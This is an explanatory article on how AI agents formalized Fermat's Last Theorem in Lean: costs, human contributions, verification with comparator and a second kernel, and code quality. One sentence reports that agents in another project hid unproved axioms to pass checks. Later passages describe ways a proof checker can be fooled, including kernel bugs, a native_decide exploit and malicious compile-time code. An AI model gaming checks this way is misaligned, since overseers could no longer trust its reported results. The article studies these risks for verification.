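In September, Anthropic wrote that Claude had worked "largely autonomously". In November, Martin and colleagues wrote that the same run had relied on Prove2Me and "direction from a researcher", and they attributed the work to "a researcher and dozens of agents". Peng co-wrote the November post with four others, so this is partly his own description of his role.

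The two accounts are compatible. Anthropic had already mentioned Peng's instructions in September, and the word "largely" is consistent with them. Both accounts are accurate if Peng sometimes told the agents what to work on and they worked out how to do it.

The September announcement was about what Claude had achieved. The November post compared the August run with a new one that no researcher steered, so Peng's part in August was more relevant to that post.

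The accounts give different impressions of how much his direction mattered. The length of his messages doesn't show their effect, because a few words can move dozens of agents to a branch that is holding up the others. The two published instructions total about 15 words, compared with the six billion tokens the agents generated. Measuring the effect would require the dates of all his messages and a record of what the agents were doing before and after each one.

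"Autonomously" describes well how the agents wrote statements and proofs, if Anthropic's account is complete. It applies less clearly to the management of the project, because Peng had some influence there and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much. A newer model later worked without a researcher steering it, although it started with a list of 60 statements.

### Earlier human work

The agents also built on work people had done before the run: Mathlib, which the 13 million lines do not include, and the Imperial College project's blueprint for the opening reduction.

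The agents adapted 106 of the finished proof's files, about one in 570, from that project and from flt-regular, the formalization for regular primes. These files are more important than their small number suggests. In an assessment published by Anthropic, Claude wrote that the code for deformation rings and Taylor–Wiles patching was partly adapted from the Imperial project's files. Both topics belong to the modularity-lifting step, one of the hardest parts of the proof.

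The agents' version of Mazur's theorem leaves out the exponents below 17. The work on regular primes covers all of them because, as Buzzard points out on Xena, the smallest irregular prime is 37.

Best, Birkbeck, Brasca and colleagues (2025) write in *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean* that they extensively improved Mathlib's number theory. They formalized tools such as discriminants and cyclotomic fields, and found problems in the existing code that have since been fixed. Anyone who builds on Mathlib benefits from this work without copying a file, so the count of adapted files does not reflect this contribution.

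Prove2Me was another large human contribution. Columbia DAPLab, which helped build it, says the Fermat result is evidence that agents' environments matter as much as their models. The Next Web goes further, saying that the failed and successful attempts used the same model and differed only in the platform. However, Anthropic has not said which model the failed attempts used.

### Six billion output tokens

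The run's total of about six billion output tokens gives these averages:

| Unit | Number in the final proof | Output tokens for each |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems with their own cards | 29,511 | 203,000 |
| Theorems and supporting lemmas together | 562,500 | 10,700 |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 460 |
| Lines without generated boilerplate | 10.5 million | 570 |

A line of Lean is much shorter than 460 tokens. At ten tokens a line, the 10.5 million lines would contain about 105 million tokens, less than 2% of the total output. The rest must have gone into things like reasoning, failed proofs, reviews, explanations and messages.

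The excerpts show that an agent can generate a lot of text without adding to the proof. On Day 5, for example, an agent wrote several hundred words about whether the prime 5 would cause a problem in the Taylor–Wiles argument, and concluded that it would not. None of this reasoning is in the finished code, but it may still have been worth the tokens.

The total also implies that the agents relied heavily on records outside their context windows. If there were between 24 and 96 agents, each generated an average of 62 to 250 million tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists a context window of one million tokens for most recent Claude models. An average agent's output would have filled a window of that size about 6 to 23 times a day, not counting the files and error messages it read.

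### An estimate of the price

Anthropic has not published the cost of the run. The internal model that ran the agents has no public price, but Claude Fable 5.1, which is roughly comparable, does. In Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), the standard price of Fable 5.1 is $50 per million output tokens. The output would therefore have cost

```text
6,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $300,000
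```

That is about $10 for each theorem in the final proof, or 2.3 cents a line. The price list took effect two weeks after the run ended, but the older Claude Fable 5 has the same output price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a lower price for the successor, $40 per million output tokens, at which the same output would cost $240,000.

Anthropic also offers a 50% discount for batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests and collects the answers later. This would reduce the estimate to $150,000, but batch processing suits agents badly because an agent that compiles a file has to read the result before deciding what to do next. It would have to wait for a new batch at every step.

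The largest cost missing from the $300,000 is probably input. Each time an agent uses a tool, the harness sends the model the result along with the conversation so far, so nearly the same text may count as input hundreds of times. Anthropic charges much less for recently cached text, but the total can still be large.

Suppose that an agent has 200,000 tokens of context. In one step it generates 1,000 tokens and receives a 1,000-token error message from Lean. At Fable 5.1 prices, the step would cost 12.5 cents:

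| Part of the step | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New output | 1,000 | $50.00 | $0.050 |
| Earlier context, read from the cache | 200,000 | $0.25 | $0.050 |
| Output and error message, stored in the cache | 2,000 | $12.50 | $0.025 |

The agents would need six million such steps to generate six billion tokens, and the total would be $750,000 instead of $300,000. Without a cache, reading the earlier context would cost $2 a step, or $12 million for the whole run.

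These step sizes are made up. If the agents wrote longer passages between tool calls, input would add much less to the cost. The cache in this example keeps text for only five minutes, so if Lean took longer than that to compile a file, storing the whole context again would cost another $2.50. A better estimate would require Anthropic to publish the number of input tokens and how many of them came from the cache.

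The $300,000 also leaves out these costs:

- Machines. The agents and the platform needed computers to compile Lean. Anthropic reports that one clean build of the final proof takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores, with 512 GiB of memory. During the run, the agents also had to compile many drafts and failed proofs.
- Staff. Anthropic has not said how many people worked on the run or for how long. Developing Prove2Me also took time at three universities.
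- The failed attempts. Anthropic gives the six billion tokens as the total for the successful run, so the figure probably excludes the earlier attempts, which supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines.
- The development of the model itself, which Anthropic did not train for this one project.

The estimate also errs in the other direction, because it uses list prices, which are what customers pay. The Next Web makes the same $300,000 calculation and points out that running a model costs the company less than it charges. The estimate is useful as a guide to what an outside customer might have paid for the output, but not to what Anthropic spent.

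### Comparison with the Imperial College grant

When Anthropic announced the proof, Buzzard wrote on Xena that he had received £1 million for five years of work, and wondered whether Anthropic had spent more in eleven days.

At $1.30 to the pound, his grant is worth $1.3 million. That is more than four times the estimate for output tokens alone, but less than twice the $750,000 in the example that includes input tokens. Adding salaries and the failed attempts could close the remaining gap, so the public figures are not enough to answer his question.

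The agents proved more than Buzzard had promised to, but the grant also pays for his contributions to Mathlib and his guide to the modern proof, neither of which the agents took on. His project runs until 2029, so nobody can yet compare the finished products.

The £1 million grant is also not the full cost of the human effort. The project's page describes it as a multi-author open-source project, and the grant may not cover every contributor. The costs of the human and agent efforts also partly overlap, because the agents reused work that the grant helped pay for.

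### Vinogradov's theorem on three subscriptions

Anthropic formalized Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days using three personal Claude Max plans, which gives some idea of what people can do without a large budget.

The proof uses the Hardy–Littlewood circle method, which expresses the number of ways to write n as a sum of three primes as an integral over the points of a circle. Points near fractions with small denominators give the main contribution. The rest of the proof shows that the other points together contribute less, so the total cannot be zero when n is odd and large enough. The two estimates could naturally be given to different agents, although Anthropic does not say how its agents divided the work.

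Chen and colleagues price a Max plan at roughly $200 a month, so three plans cost about $600 for a full month, one five-hundredth of the $300,000 estimate for Fermat's Last Theorem. But as with the June and July missions on Prove2Me, the subscription price is not a measure of how much computing the agents used. At Fable 5.1's list price, $600 would buy only 12 million output tokens, and a subscriber may be able to use more than that.

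Anthropic concludes that people with consumer subscriptions could formalize major results together if they had the right software. The Vinogradov experiment supports this for a theorem of moderate size, at least when Anthropic's own researchers run the agents. It is weaker evidence for a project as large as Fermat's Last Theorem, because Anthropic has not published the experiment's token count or the length of the finished proof.

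## From "proved" on the platform to a checked proof

When Prove2Me marked the root as proved on the evening of 17 August, no computer had yet checked the proof as a whole. The platform had compiled each card's proof separately, using only the statements of the cards which that card imports. Anthropic's team then recompiled the cards elsewhere, joined them into a single Lean project, and ran two outside checking tools on the released files.

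### What the mark on the platform meant

When Lean compiles the proof of `step_two` from the earlier example, the file contains `sorry` in place of a proof of `step_one`, even if another agent has already proved `step_one` in a different file. The mark on `step_two` therefore depends on two separate compilations and on the platform's record that they fit together. If that record is right, a complete proof exists by the induction argument given earlier, but Lean has checked its parts only separately.

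Working this way also makes Lean's list of axioms less useful as a safeguard. The list shows a missing proof as `sorryAx`. On the platform, it also shows `sorryAx` for every proof that uses an open or proved card, because the imported statements all contain `sorry`. A reader therefore can't tell from the list alone whether `sorryAx` comes from a normal import or from a gap in the proof itself.

These are the main faults that could have survived card-by-card checking, or could affect any Lean proof, with the checks that would find them:

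| Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|
| The platform marked a card as proved by mistake | Recompiling every card elsewhere |
| A proof has a different type from its card | Comparing types in the recheck; the single build |
| Two cards use one name for different definitions | The single build |
| Two proofs need different versions of Lean or Mathlib | The single build |
| A proof contains a hidden axiom or `sorry` | The axiom lists in the recheck, the single build and comparator |
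| Cards import each other in a loop | The graph check in the recheck; the single build |
| The final theorem does not mean what it appears to | The derivation of Mathlib's statement; comparator |
| Code in the project interferes with Lean as it compiles | Comparator's replay of the proof |
| Lean's kernel has a bug | nanoda, a second kernel |

### Recompiling the cards

On the morning of Tuesday 18 August, the team recompiled all 29,511 cards from source, outside the platform, so nobody had to trust the platform's marks.

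The plan from the night before, which Anthropic published, allowed each proof to use only the three standard axioms and its declared imports. For `step_two`, the only declared import is `step_one`. Naming each import separately solves the problem with `sorryAx`, because a real gap or an undeclared import would then show up as an extra entry in the proof's list of axioms.

This test would not catch a loop like the one between the false cards 1 = 2 and 2 = 1, because each card uses only the import it declares. The recheck therefore also had to cover the whole graph.

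After the recheck, the argument that the pieces formed a complete proof still relied on a program that compared types and lists. Lean had not yet combined the pieces.

### One Lean project

The team did that the next day. In the single project, a proof that imports `step_one` gets the proved theorem, not a placeholder. Lean has to finish compiling a file before it can compile anything that imports it, so it can't compile files that import each other in a loop. Every file also has to work with the same versions of Lean and Mathlib.

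Mismatched definitions cause an error here too. Suppose one card uses the name `Level` for a positive whole number, and another uses it for any whole number from 0 upwards. Each card could compile on its own with its own definition file, but in a single project Lean would report that the name is already taken. If somebody renamed one definition, a theorem about either still couldn't be used where a proof needed the other.

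Joining the files takes some work even when the mathematics is right. Every proof on the platform is named `solution`, which causes no conflict as long as no proof imports another, but in a single project the names have to be different. In its update, the agent allowed about a week for removing duplicates before this build, but the team had the build within two days of the end of the run.

The build fails unless the final theorem depends on exactly Lean's three standard axioms, so a single `sorry` in any proof the theorem relies on would cause a failure.

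A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores, or up to 563 core-hours. An eight-core laptop would need about three days, even with enough memory and equally fast cores, so few readers can repeat the build at home.

### Deriving Mathlib's statement

Mathlib already contains a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, under the name `FermatLastTheorem`, without a proof. It requires a, b and c to be different from 0, whereas the theorem the agents proved requires them to be greater than 0. For natural numbers these conditions are equivalent, and the single build derives Mathlib's version from the agents'. The derivation needs only a few lines, for example:

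```lean
theorem mathlib_version : FermatLastTheorem :=
  fun n hn a b c ha hb hc =>
    fermat_last_theorem n hn a b c
      (Nat.pos_of_ne_zero ha)
      (Nat.pos_of_ne_zero hb)
      (Nat.pos_of_ne_zero hc)
```

`Nat.pos_of_ne_zero` is the lemma that a natural number other than 0 is positive. The rest passes the same numbers from one theorem to the other.

This step matters because the agents wrote thousands of their own definitions, some narrower than the usual ones. If one of those definitions had made the final theorem weaker than it looked, Lean would not have accepted the derivation. Mathlib's contributors wrote their statement independently of Anthropic, and a reader can look it up in the library.

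### Comparator

A Lean theorem can look right and still mean something else. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gave an example in which somebody changes the meaning of the plus sign. This is a similar one:

```lean
local instance : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩

theorem strange_sum : (2 : Nat) + 3 = 6 := by rfl
```

The first line makes `+` stand for multiplication in the rest of the file. The theorem is then true, since 2 times 3 is 6, and its proof uses no forbidden axiom. Rute's version passed the ordinary build, the axiom check and an existing checking tool, and Lean still displayed the statement with a plus sign. The kernel was right to accept the proof, because it checks what the symbols stand for, not how they look.

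Comparator is a tool for catching this kind of thing. Henrik Böving wrote it at the Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that develops Lean. It is meant for cases where one person states a theorem and another person or an AI supplies the proof. The user provides a short reference file with the statement, the file with the proof, and a list of permitted axioms, according to comparator's page in Lean's package registry. The reference file for Fermat's Last Theorem imports only Mathlib, so nothing the agents wrote can change the meaning of its symbols.

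Anthropic reports three results from running comparator on the released files:

- The theorem in the proof is exactly the one in the reference file.
- The proof uses no axioms beyond the three standard ones.
- Lean's kernel accepted the entire proof again when comparator replayed it from scratch.

The replay guards against malicious code in the agents' Lean files. Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation, which is how people write new proof commands. These programs run in the same process as the kernel, so a malicious one could interfere with it. Comparator exports the finished proof to a file and has a fresh copy of the kernel check it without running the agents' programs.

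According to Anthropic's announcement, a comparator confirmed the match with Mathlib's own statement of the theorem. Anthropic's longer document separates this into two steps, in which the comparator matches the agents' theorem to the reference file and the build derives Mathlib's version.

Comparator was still a new tool in December 2025, when Rute called it a beta version at best and encouraged people to test it (*Does anyone use Comparator?*, 2025).

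### A second kernel

Comparator's replay uses the same kernel that originally accepted the proof, so a bug in that kernel could affect both checks. Anthropic therefore also ran nanoda, an independent implementation of the Lean kernel's rules in another language, Rust. It accepted every declaration in the proof, including the agents' roughly half a million supporting lemmas.

The team had to patch nanoda to make it fast enough for a proof of this size. Anthropic says that the two patches are small, that it has published them, and that they don't change the rules for accepting a proof. Readers can check this by reading the patches, which is much easier than reading the proof.

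### Buzzard's own check

Buzzard also compiled the released code, ran comparator on it, and wrote on Xena that "it checks out". He counted over 13.4 million lines and found that they take nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib on a machine with 96 cores.

Buzzard's check confirms that someone outside Anthropic could reproduce the main result. The check was not fully independent, because Anthropic gave him access to the large machine he used. His post doesn't mention nanoda, so the report that a second kernel accepted the proof comes only from Anthropic.

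The Next Web reports that Buzzard went beyond the standard checks by asking an AI agent to find every line of code that was neither a definition nor part of a proof. The agent found about 100 lines, which Buzzard read himself. They defined a convenience tactic, a new proof command. Code meant to interfere with Lean would most naturally be among lines like these. The search could have missed such code, because it relied on an agent and because a proof can also contain code that runs during compilation. But Buzzard thought it extremely unlikely that a trick had completed the proof, partly because the code plainly develops the mathematics the argument needs.

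Cheating was worth looking for, because some agents in the AutoformBot project had hidden unproved axioms deep in their code.

### The very short "proof" of 9 September

Five days after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The article shows an invalid proof, short enough to fit in a screenshot, with Lean 4.33.1's blue check marks beside it. The proof relies on a bug that the company found while using GPT-5.6 to experiment with code review.

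Lean can evaluate an expression by following the logical definitions step by step, or it can compile the expression to machine code and run that, which is much faster. The two methods should always agree, but they disagreed on an extreme input to one function that extracts part of a text. The definitions gave an empty result, while the compiled code returned the whole text.

The command `native_decide` turned this disagreement into a false proof by accepting the compiled code's answer as true. One could then prove both that the piece of text was empty and that it was not, and from that contradiction prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

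*Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) explains that since February 2026, `native_decide` has run the computation and added its result to the proof as a new axiom. The kernel correctly checked that the theorem followed from its axioms, but one of those axioms was false because of a bug outside the kernel.

Lean's list of axioms for the false proof revealed the problem, because it contained a fourth axiom, from `native_decide`, in addition to the three standard ones. The check marks in the editor did not show this. Comparator would also reject the proof if the user permitted only the standard axioms.

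Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory-safety problem about three hours after the report, and a fix for the disagreement within five days. The bug affects all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the test release 4.34.0-rc1 contains the fixes.

Judging by the checks already described, the bug fairly clearly does not affect Anthropic's formalization. If any of the 29,511 theorems had relied on `native_decide`, the final theorem would have had an extra axiom, and the single build would have failed. Comparator also found no extra axiom. Trail of Bits contrasts the formalization with its own tiny proof but does not say whether the bug affects it. Lean's release notes for its July and August patches, which appeared before the announcement, do not address the question either.

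nanoda's acceptance helps with a less direct possibility. A program in the agents' code might conceivably have used the memory problem to disturb Lean as it ran. nanoda is a separate program in Rust and does not run Lean's compiled text functions, so this would not have made it accept a false proof. But a second kernel is not enough to rule out the published trick itself. Any kernel will accept conclusions that follow from a false axiom if the user allows the axiom, so somebody still has to check the list.

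### Bugs in the kernels themselves

More serious bugs came to light that summer. A soundness bug in a kernel lets it accept a proof of a false statement without any extra axiom, so the list of axioms looks normal. Lean's developers fixed several in the weeks around the Fermat run:

| Bug in Lean's kernel | Fixed | Did it also affect nanoda? |
|---|---|---|
| It did not fully check certain nested data types | 28 July | No |
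| It combined remembered comparisons in a way that could give wrong answers | 21 August | No |
| A counter used to manage memory could overflow | 21 August | No |
| It misjudged whether some badly formed expressions were propositions | 21 August | Yes |

The July bug in Lean's kernel could get a false proof past comparator, according to the release notes for version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026). nanoda did not have this bug, but it had a different one. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, showed that a single false proof could exploit both, shortly after nanoda's developers had fixed theirs.

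The bug with remembered comparisons was subtle. The kernel constantly has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. To save time, it remembered its positive answers and chained them together, so if A equaled B and B equaled C, it took A to equal C. But the kernel's direct comparison of A and C can fail to find a match that the chain supplies. The answer then depended on which comparisons the kernel had made before, and a carefully made input could turn this into a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the bug after finding it with the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits. According to the notes by Lean (2026) for version 4.33.1, nanoda catches both.

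The last bug in the table is the most important for judging the Fermat proof, because nanoda also accepted the false proof. Two kernels written by different people can still have the same bug, especially if one follows the design of the other. Lean's developers believe a third kernel, lean4lean, does not have this bug, but Anthropic does not list lean4lean among the tools it used.

It is not entirely clear which of these bugs were still present when Anthropic checked the proof. The August patch came out four days after the run ended, after the recheck and the first single build. By about the end of August, the agents' code had moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, but Anthropic's document does not specify whether this was 4.33.0 or the patched 4.33.1. According to The Next Web, Buzzard said that OpenAI's models had found no soundness problems in the version used. That would fit 4.33.1 better, since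 those models had found one of the bugs it fixed.

None of this is evidence that the Fermat proof is wrong. A proof written in good faith is unlikely to contain the very unusual inputs that trigger these bugs. To exploit one deliberately, an agent would have had to find a suitable bug, hide an exploit in the code, and get it past nanoda. OpenAI's results show that an AI system can find such bugs, so it makes sense to rebuild the proof with newer checkers as they become available.

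### What a reader still has to trust

A reader who wants to rely on the proof has to read the short final statement. It uses the definitions of natural numbers, addition, powers and order, which Lean and Mathlib users rely on every day.

The reader also has to accept Lean's three standard axioms and the logical rules the kernels apply, and trust that someone ran the checks correctly on a working machine. For a false theorem to get through, Lean's kernel and nanoda would both have to wrongly accept the same proof. That is unlikely, but the August bug showed that it is possible.

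The final check does not depend on the agents being honest, careful or good at mathematics, because it does not use their reviews, estimates or explanations.

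## What kind of proof the divided work produced

The computer checks confirm that the agents' code proves Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean accepts a valid proof even if it is repetitive or inelegant. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude how the code compares with the Imperial College project's and what might keep it out of Mathlib. Most of the published figures on the code's quality come from Claude's answers. Anthropic does not say whether anyone recounted them, though few of them make the code look good.

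### Repeated lemmas

About two in five theorem statements in the proof files also appear word for word in another proof file. About a fifth of the lines in these files belong to exact copies of declarations found elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files.

Much of the repetition comes from how Prove2Me divides the work. Suppose an agent proving card A needs to know that n(n + 1) is even. It writes this as a small lemma in its proof file, above `solution`. An agent working on card B can import card A, but it gets only A's statement, not the lemma. It can prove the lemma again, copy the text, or publish the lemma as a separate card. Publishing means searching for existing versions, writing a description and submitting the statement, which is more work than a three-line proof. Each agent saves time by repeating the lemma, and after eleven days there are hundreds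 of copies.

Isolation is probably not the only cause of duplication. The agents in the textbook project by Gloeckle and colleagues shared their files and still defined the same object three times. In a Hacker News thread started by jlebar (2026), a reader who had used Claude Fable for formalization complained that it re-proves results inside other proofs unless someone stops it.

*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compares Mathlib with two other human-written Lean libraries and four AI-generated ones. It leaves out the Fermat proof, which takes a lot of resources to build and analyze, but its results help separate the possible causes. The paper counts inline claims, which are facts that an author states and proves within a longer proof, where no other theorem can use them. The AI-generated libraries contain 0.81 to 3.22 inline claims per theorem, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in the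 human-written ones. Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs, also written by people, has 0.89, so some of the difference may come from aiming at a particular theorem.

The archive is much closer to the rest of Mathlib in its share of declarations marked private, meaning that no other file can use them. That share is 3.3% in the archive and 14 to 37% in the AI-generated libraries. In the Fermat proof, about 95% of the theorems and lemmas are local to one proof file. The two measures are not quite the same, because a local lemma need not carry Lean's `private` label, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the one-file-per-proof design had its own effect.

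### Preambles and slow proofs

Automatically generated preambles take up 31% of the code's bytes. They are blocks of commands in the Lean files, and they do a different job from the preamble field on a card, which lists imports. Their purpose is to switch off two things that Lean would otherwise use automatically:

- Instances, which are registered facts of a standard kind, such as the fact that whole numbers form a ring. Lean looks them up by itself whenever a proof needs them.
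- Simp lemmas, which are equations that the command `simp` uses to simplify expressions.

Both usually take effect in every file that imports them, even indirectly, so a new import can break an old proof. Here is a small example:

```lean
theorem solution (n k : Nat) (h : n + n = k) : 0 + (n + n) = k := by
  simp
  exact h
```

The command `simp` removes the 0 and leaves n + n = k, which is exactly the hypothesis `h`. Now suppose that another agent has registered `step_one`, which says that n + n = 2 · n, as a simp lemma. If this file starts to import it, `simp` goes one step further and leaves 2 · n = k. The last line then fails, although the theorem is still true. One line above the proof prevents this:

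```lean
attribute [-simp] step_one
```

On Prove2Me, each proof compiled with a limited set of imports. In a single project of more than 60,000 files, the same proof could pick up instances and simp lemmas that its author had never seen. The preambles preserve the environment in which each proof originally compiled. Anthropic does not say when the team added them, but they would have been needed most when the team joined the files together.

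Mathlib's contributors solve this problem differently. The library compiles as a whole, so anyone who adds a simp lemma has to fix the proofs it breaks. Working this way is slower, but afterwards everyone can use the lemma without thinking about it.

Many of the agents' proofs also need a lot of computing. Lean limits how much work it will do on each declaration, measured in units called heartbeats. The project's default limit was 20 times Lean's. About 11,700 files set their own limits, some of them 2,000 times Lean's default and some with no limit. Mathlib has five such settings, each for a single declaration. An agent on Prove2Me had little reason to speed up a slow proof once the platform had accepted it, because other agents imported only the statement. This may help explain why the code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, although it has only about six times as many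 lines.

The move from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, gives the clearest measure of how much maintenance the proof needs. It changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files (26%). Of these, 5,672 (19% of all the proof files) needed individual repair. The other 1,948 presumably needed only simple changes that a program could make in bulk.

Separate files let many agents work on such repairs at the same time, since a new proof of an unchanged statement cannot break the proofs that use it. Copies make the repairs harder, because an update that breaks the proof of a lemma in one file may break it in 300 others. New repairs are also needed regularly. By November, the libraries that Asher and Pellegrino measured were using Lean 4.34 to 4.36.

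### How long the proof is

Published accounts give several totals for the proof's length. The table compares each with the 2.36 million lines that Asher and Pellegrino counted in Mathlib in November.

| Count | Lines | Compared with Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rounded total | 13 million | 5.5 times |
| Buzzard's count | over 13.4 million | 5.7 times |
| Claude's figure | 13.5 million | 5.7 times |
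| Anthropic's total without generated boilerplate | 10.5 million | 4.5 times |

The first three figures are consistent with a single total slightly under 13.5 million lines. If so, the boilerplate is closer to 3 million lines than to the 2.5 million found by subtracting Anthropic's rounded numbers. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the proof is over five times the size of Mathlib, while Claude said six times. Both are reasonable, since Mathlib was smaller in the spring and 13.5 million lines is exactly six times its April size.

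Removing the exact copies and the boilerplate would leave roughly eight million lines, a little over three times Mathlib. This would not mean that the agents had formalized three times as much mathematics, because Mathlib's contributors try to prove each result once, in a general form, while the agents often proved several narrow versions. Claude made the same point about its own figure, calling it a raw count of things built differently.

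### Theorems in the form the argument needed

The named theorems in the proof are narrower than the ones in textbooks. Mazur's torsion theorem, for example, lists every possible group of rational points of finite order on an elliptic curve over the rational numbers. The agents needed it only for Frey curves and primes p ≥ 17. Their versions of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, modularity lifting and Ribet's theorem are restricted too. The project's documentation warns against citing any of these versions as a formalization of the general theorem.

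This also follows from working backwards from one goal. A card only has to be strong enough for the proofs that import it, and a more general statement usually takes longer to prove. For example, proving the lemma from Day 4 for a large class of elliptic curves required level lowering, but proving it for the Frey curve alone took only a short calculation.

Some definitions are narrow in another way. Claude notes that modularity and semistability (a condition on how badly a curve can behave at each prime) are properties of a chosen equation in the code. One curve can have many equations. Here are two for the same curve:

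```text
y² = x³ − x
Y² = X³ − 81X     where X = 9x and Y = 27y
```

Modulo 3, the first equation still describes a smooth curve. The second becomes Y² = X³, which has a sharp point at zero, so someone who looked only at this equation would wrongly conclude that the curve has bad reduction at 3. In the Fermat proof, the agents could choose suitable equations, but anyone using the definitions for other curves would have to keep track of which equation each theorem is about.

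### Asher's comparison with the papers

Asher examined these differences in an audit published two days after Anthropic's announcement. He chose parts of the papers, and his two AI agents compared them with a fixed version of the code. The second agent also challenged the first agent's report and looked for declarations the first had missed.

One comparison concerned what it means for an elliptic curve to be modular. The Lean definition asks for a modular form whose coefficients match the curve's point counts. For example, take the curve y² + y = x³ − x² and a modular form of level 11 that starts

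```text
q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + …
```

Modulo 2 the curve has five points, including the point at infinity, and 2 + 1 − 5 = −2 is the coefficient of q². Modulo 3 it also has five points, and 3 + 1 − 5 = −1 is the coefficient of q³. The definition requires this agreement at every prime where the chosen equation has good reduction, apart from primes that divide the level.

Darmon, Diamond and Taylor instead give three equivalent geometric conditions. One requires a nonconstant map, defined over the rational numbers, from a certain modular curve to the elliptic curve. Mathematicians know that such a map exists whenever the coefficients match, but Asher did not find a proof of this in the code. Anyone who wanted the map for another project would have to formalize that step first.

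A second comparison was about the mod p representation of the Frey curve. The Lean definition again compares coefficients with point counts, this time modulo p, and uses a more general kind of remainder because the coefficients may not be whole numbers. Getting from the matching numbers to the paper's definition also takes a further argument here.

In other places, the Lean statements closely match the papers, or the code describes an object by listing its properties and gives the construction elsewhere. Asher found no mathematical error in the code or the literature. This is useful evidence about the parts he selected, but AI agents did much of the comparison, and it did not cover all 29,511 theorems.

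### Buzzard's assessment

Buzzard wrote on Xena that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the mathematics from the proof. He was already 99.9% sure that Fermat's Last Theorem had been proved correctly, and most number theorists were completely sure. As he understands it, the agents faithfully followed the early literature and added nothing to it.

He was much more excited about what the proof shows about formalization. If agents can formalize thousands of pages in eleven days, he expects them to start formalizing new research as it appears. He hopes this will make reviewing papers far less painful and expose results that authors assume because they are "known to the experts". He is particularly interested in the Langlands program, a large web of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to other fields, where he suspects some published arguments are incomplete.

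He also does not think his own project is over, because he still has to finish his contributions to Mathlib and write the guide to the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will write such a guide, since it has the formal proof it wanted and did not formalize the modern argument.

Claude similarly described the agents' work as a finished proof, and the Imperial College project as an unfinished library that people can read, reuse and maintain. It also pointed out that the Imperial project is working towards a general modularity lifting theorem.

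Claude also listed objects that the agents had built because Mathlib lacked them, including Hecke algebras, Jacobians of modular curves, Néron models and Tate curves. In February, Buzzard (2026) had written in *sloplib*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat site, that AI tools could perhaps already develop the Tate curve in Lean. He expected the code to be very poorly written and the proofs to be about ten times too long.

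### Could the code go into Mathlib?

Anthropic says the code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. The table's figures and its account of Mathlib's rules come from Claude.

| Mathlib | The agents' code |
|---|---|
| Every definition and major theorem has an explanation | The published files have no comments |
| Files have at most 1,500 lines, with two exceptions | Over 900 files are longer |
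| Theorems should be general, and proved once | The main theorems are restricted, and many lemmas recur |
| Contributors must understand everything they submit, even if an AI wrote it | Nobody has refereed the code as mathematics |

The agents wrote notes in their files, but these mixed mathematics with project bookkeeping, so Anthropic removed them before release. Anthropic supplied web pages for exploring the code, and Buzzard found these pages easier to use than the Lean files.

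An AI system could probably add explanations and split long files, but finding people to review the result would be harder. According to The Next Web, Buzzard says that Mathlib does not currently accept reviews by AI, and that its reviewers are reluctant to take on AI-generated code because most of what they receive is poor. Mathlib had about 3,000 open proposed changes in early September, more than 600 of them in the active review queue. At Mathlib's average growth rate up to April, adding the Fermat proof's 10.5 million lines would take about 40 years.

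How much this matters depends on what the code is for. If the aim is to certify one theorem, 300 copies of a lemma are a small problem, because Lean checks each of them and the duplicates only take extra computing time. Restricted theorems even help, because they leave less to prove. Code that never changes also does not need to be easy to maintain.

The same features are drawbacks in a library. Someone looking for a lemma has to search among thousands of machine-generated names and near-identical statements, then check whether the version they find covers their case. A mathematician working on elliptic curves in general cannot use a theorem about Frey curves. People who want a general version might reasonably write a new one, using the agents' proof as a guide, rather than extend this code.

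Claude similarly suggests that people lead new Mathlib developments of the missing objects, using the agents' files as a worked reference without copying them. Another option is to keep AI-generated results outside Mathlib. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the blogger thequantummilkman discusses a proposal by Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin for a separate library called "merely true". This would relieve Mathlib's reviewers, but somebody would still have to update the library for new versions of Lean.

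*A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) argues against stopping once code verifies a final statement, and in favour of mathematicians learning Lean and making it their own.

### Shortening and reusing the code

In September, Buzzard told Anthropic that AI-written formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon", pointing out that the Fermat proof has many layers. The agents did build on their own earlier theorems, often through long chains of cards. Reuse in other projects is a harder test, because they may need slightly different results. The November run by Martin and colleagues passed a modest version of this test by reusing 47 proved lemmas from the August code, and its proof was one-seventh as long. But it proved the same final theorem, so it gives little evidence about reuse in other parts of mathematics.

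*An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that every closed three-dimensional space without holes of a certain kind is topologically a sphere. The project cut the proof from 3.2 million lines to 2.8 million by keeping only what the final theorem depends on. The same method would probably remove less from the Fermat proof, because all 29,511 of its cards belong to the final theorem's graph. Most of the reduction would have to come from merging copies and simplifying proofs.

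Zhang and colleagues also divided their work in a way that should produce fewer duplicates. They gave each shared foundation a single owner, and mathematicians reviewed about 90 milestone statements that the agents used as common reference points. They sometimes made a milestone stronger than its first use required so that agents would not have to rebuild the same object later. This takes more human planning than the Fermat run seems to have had.

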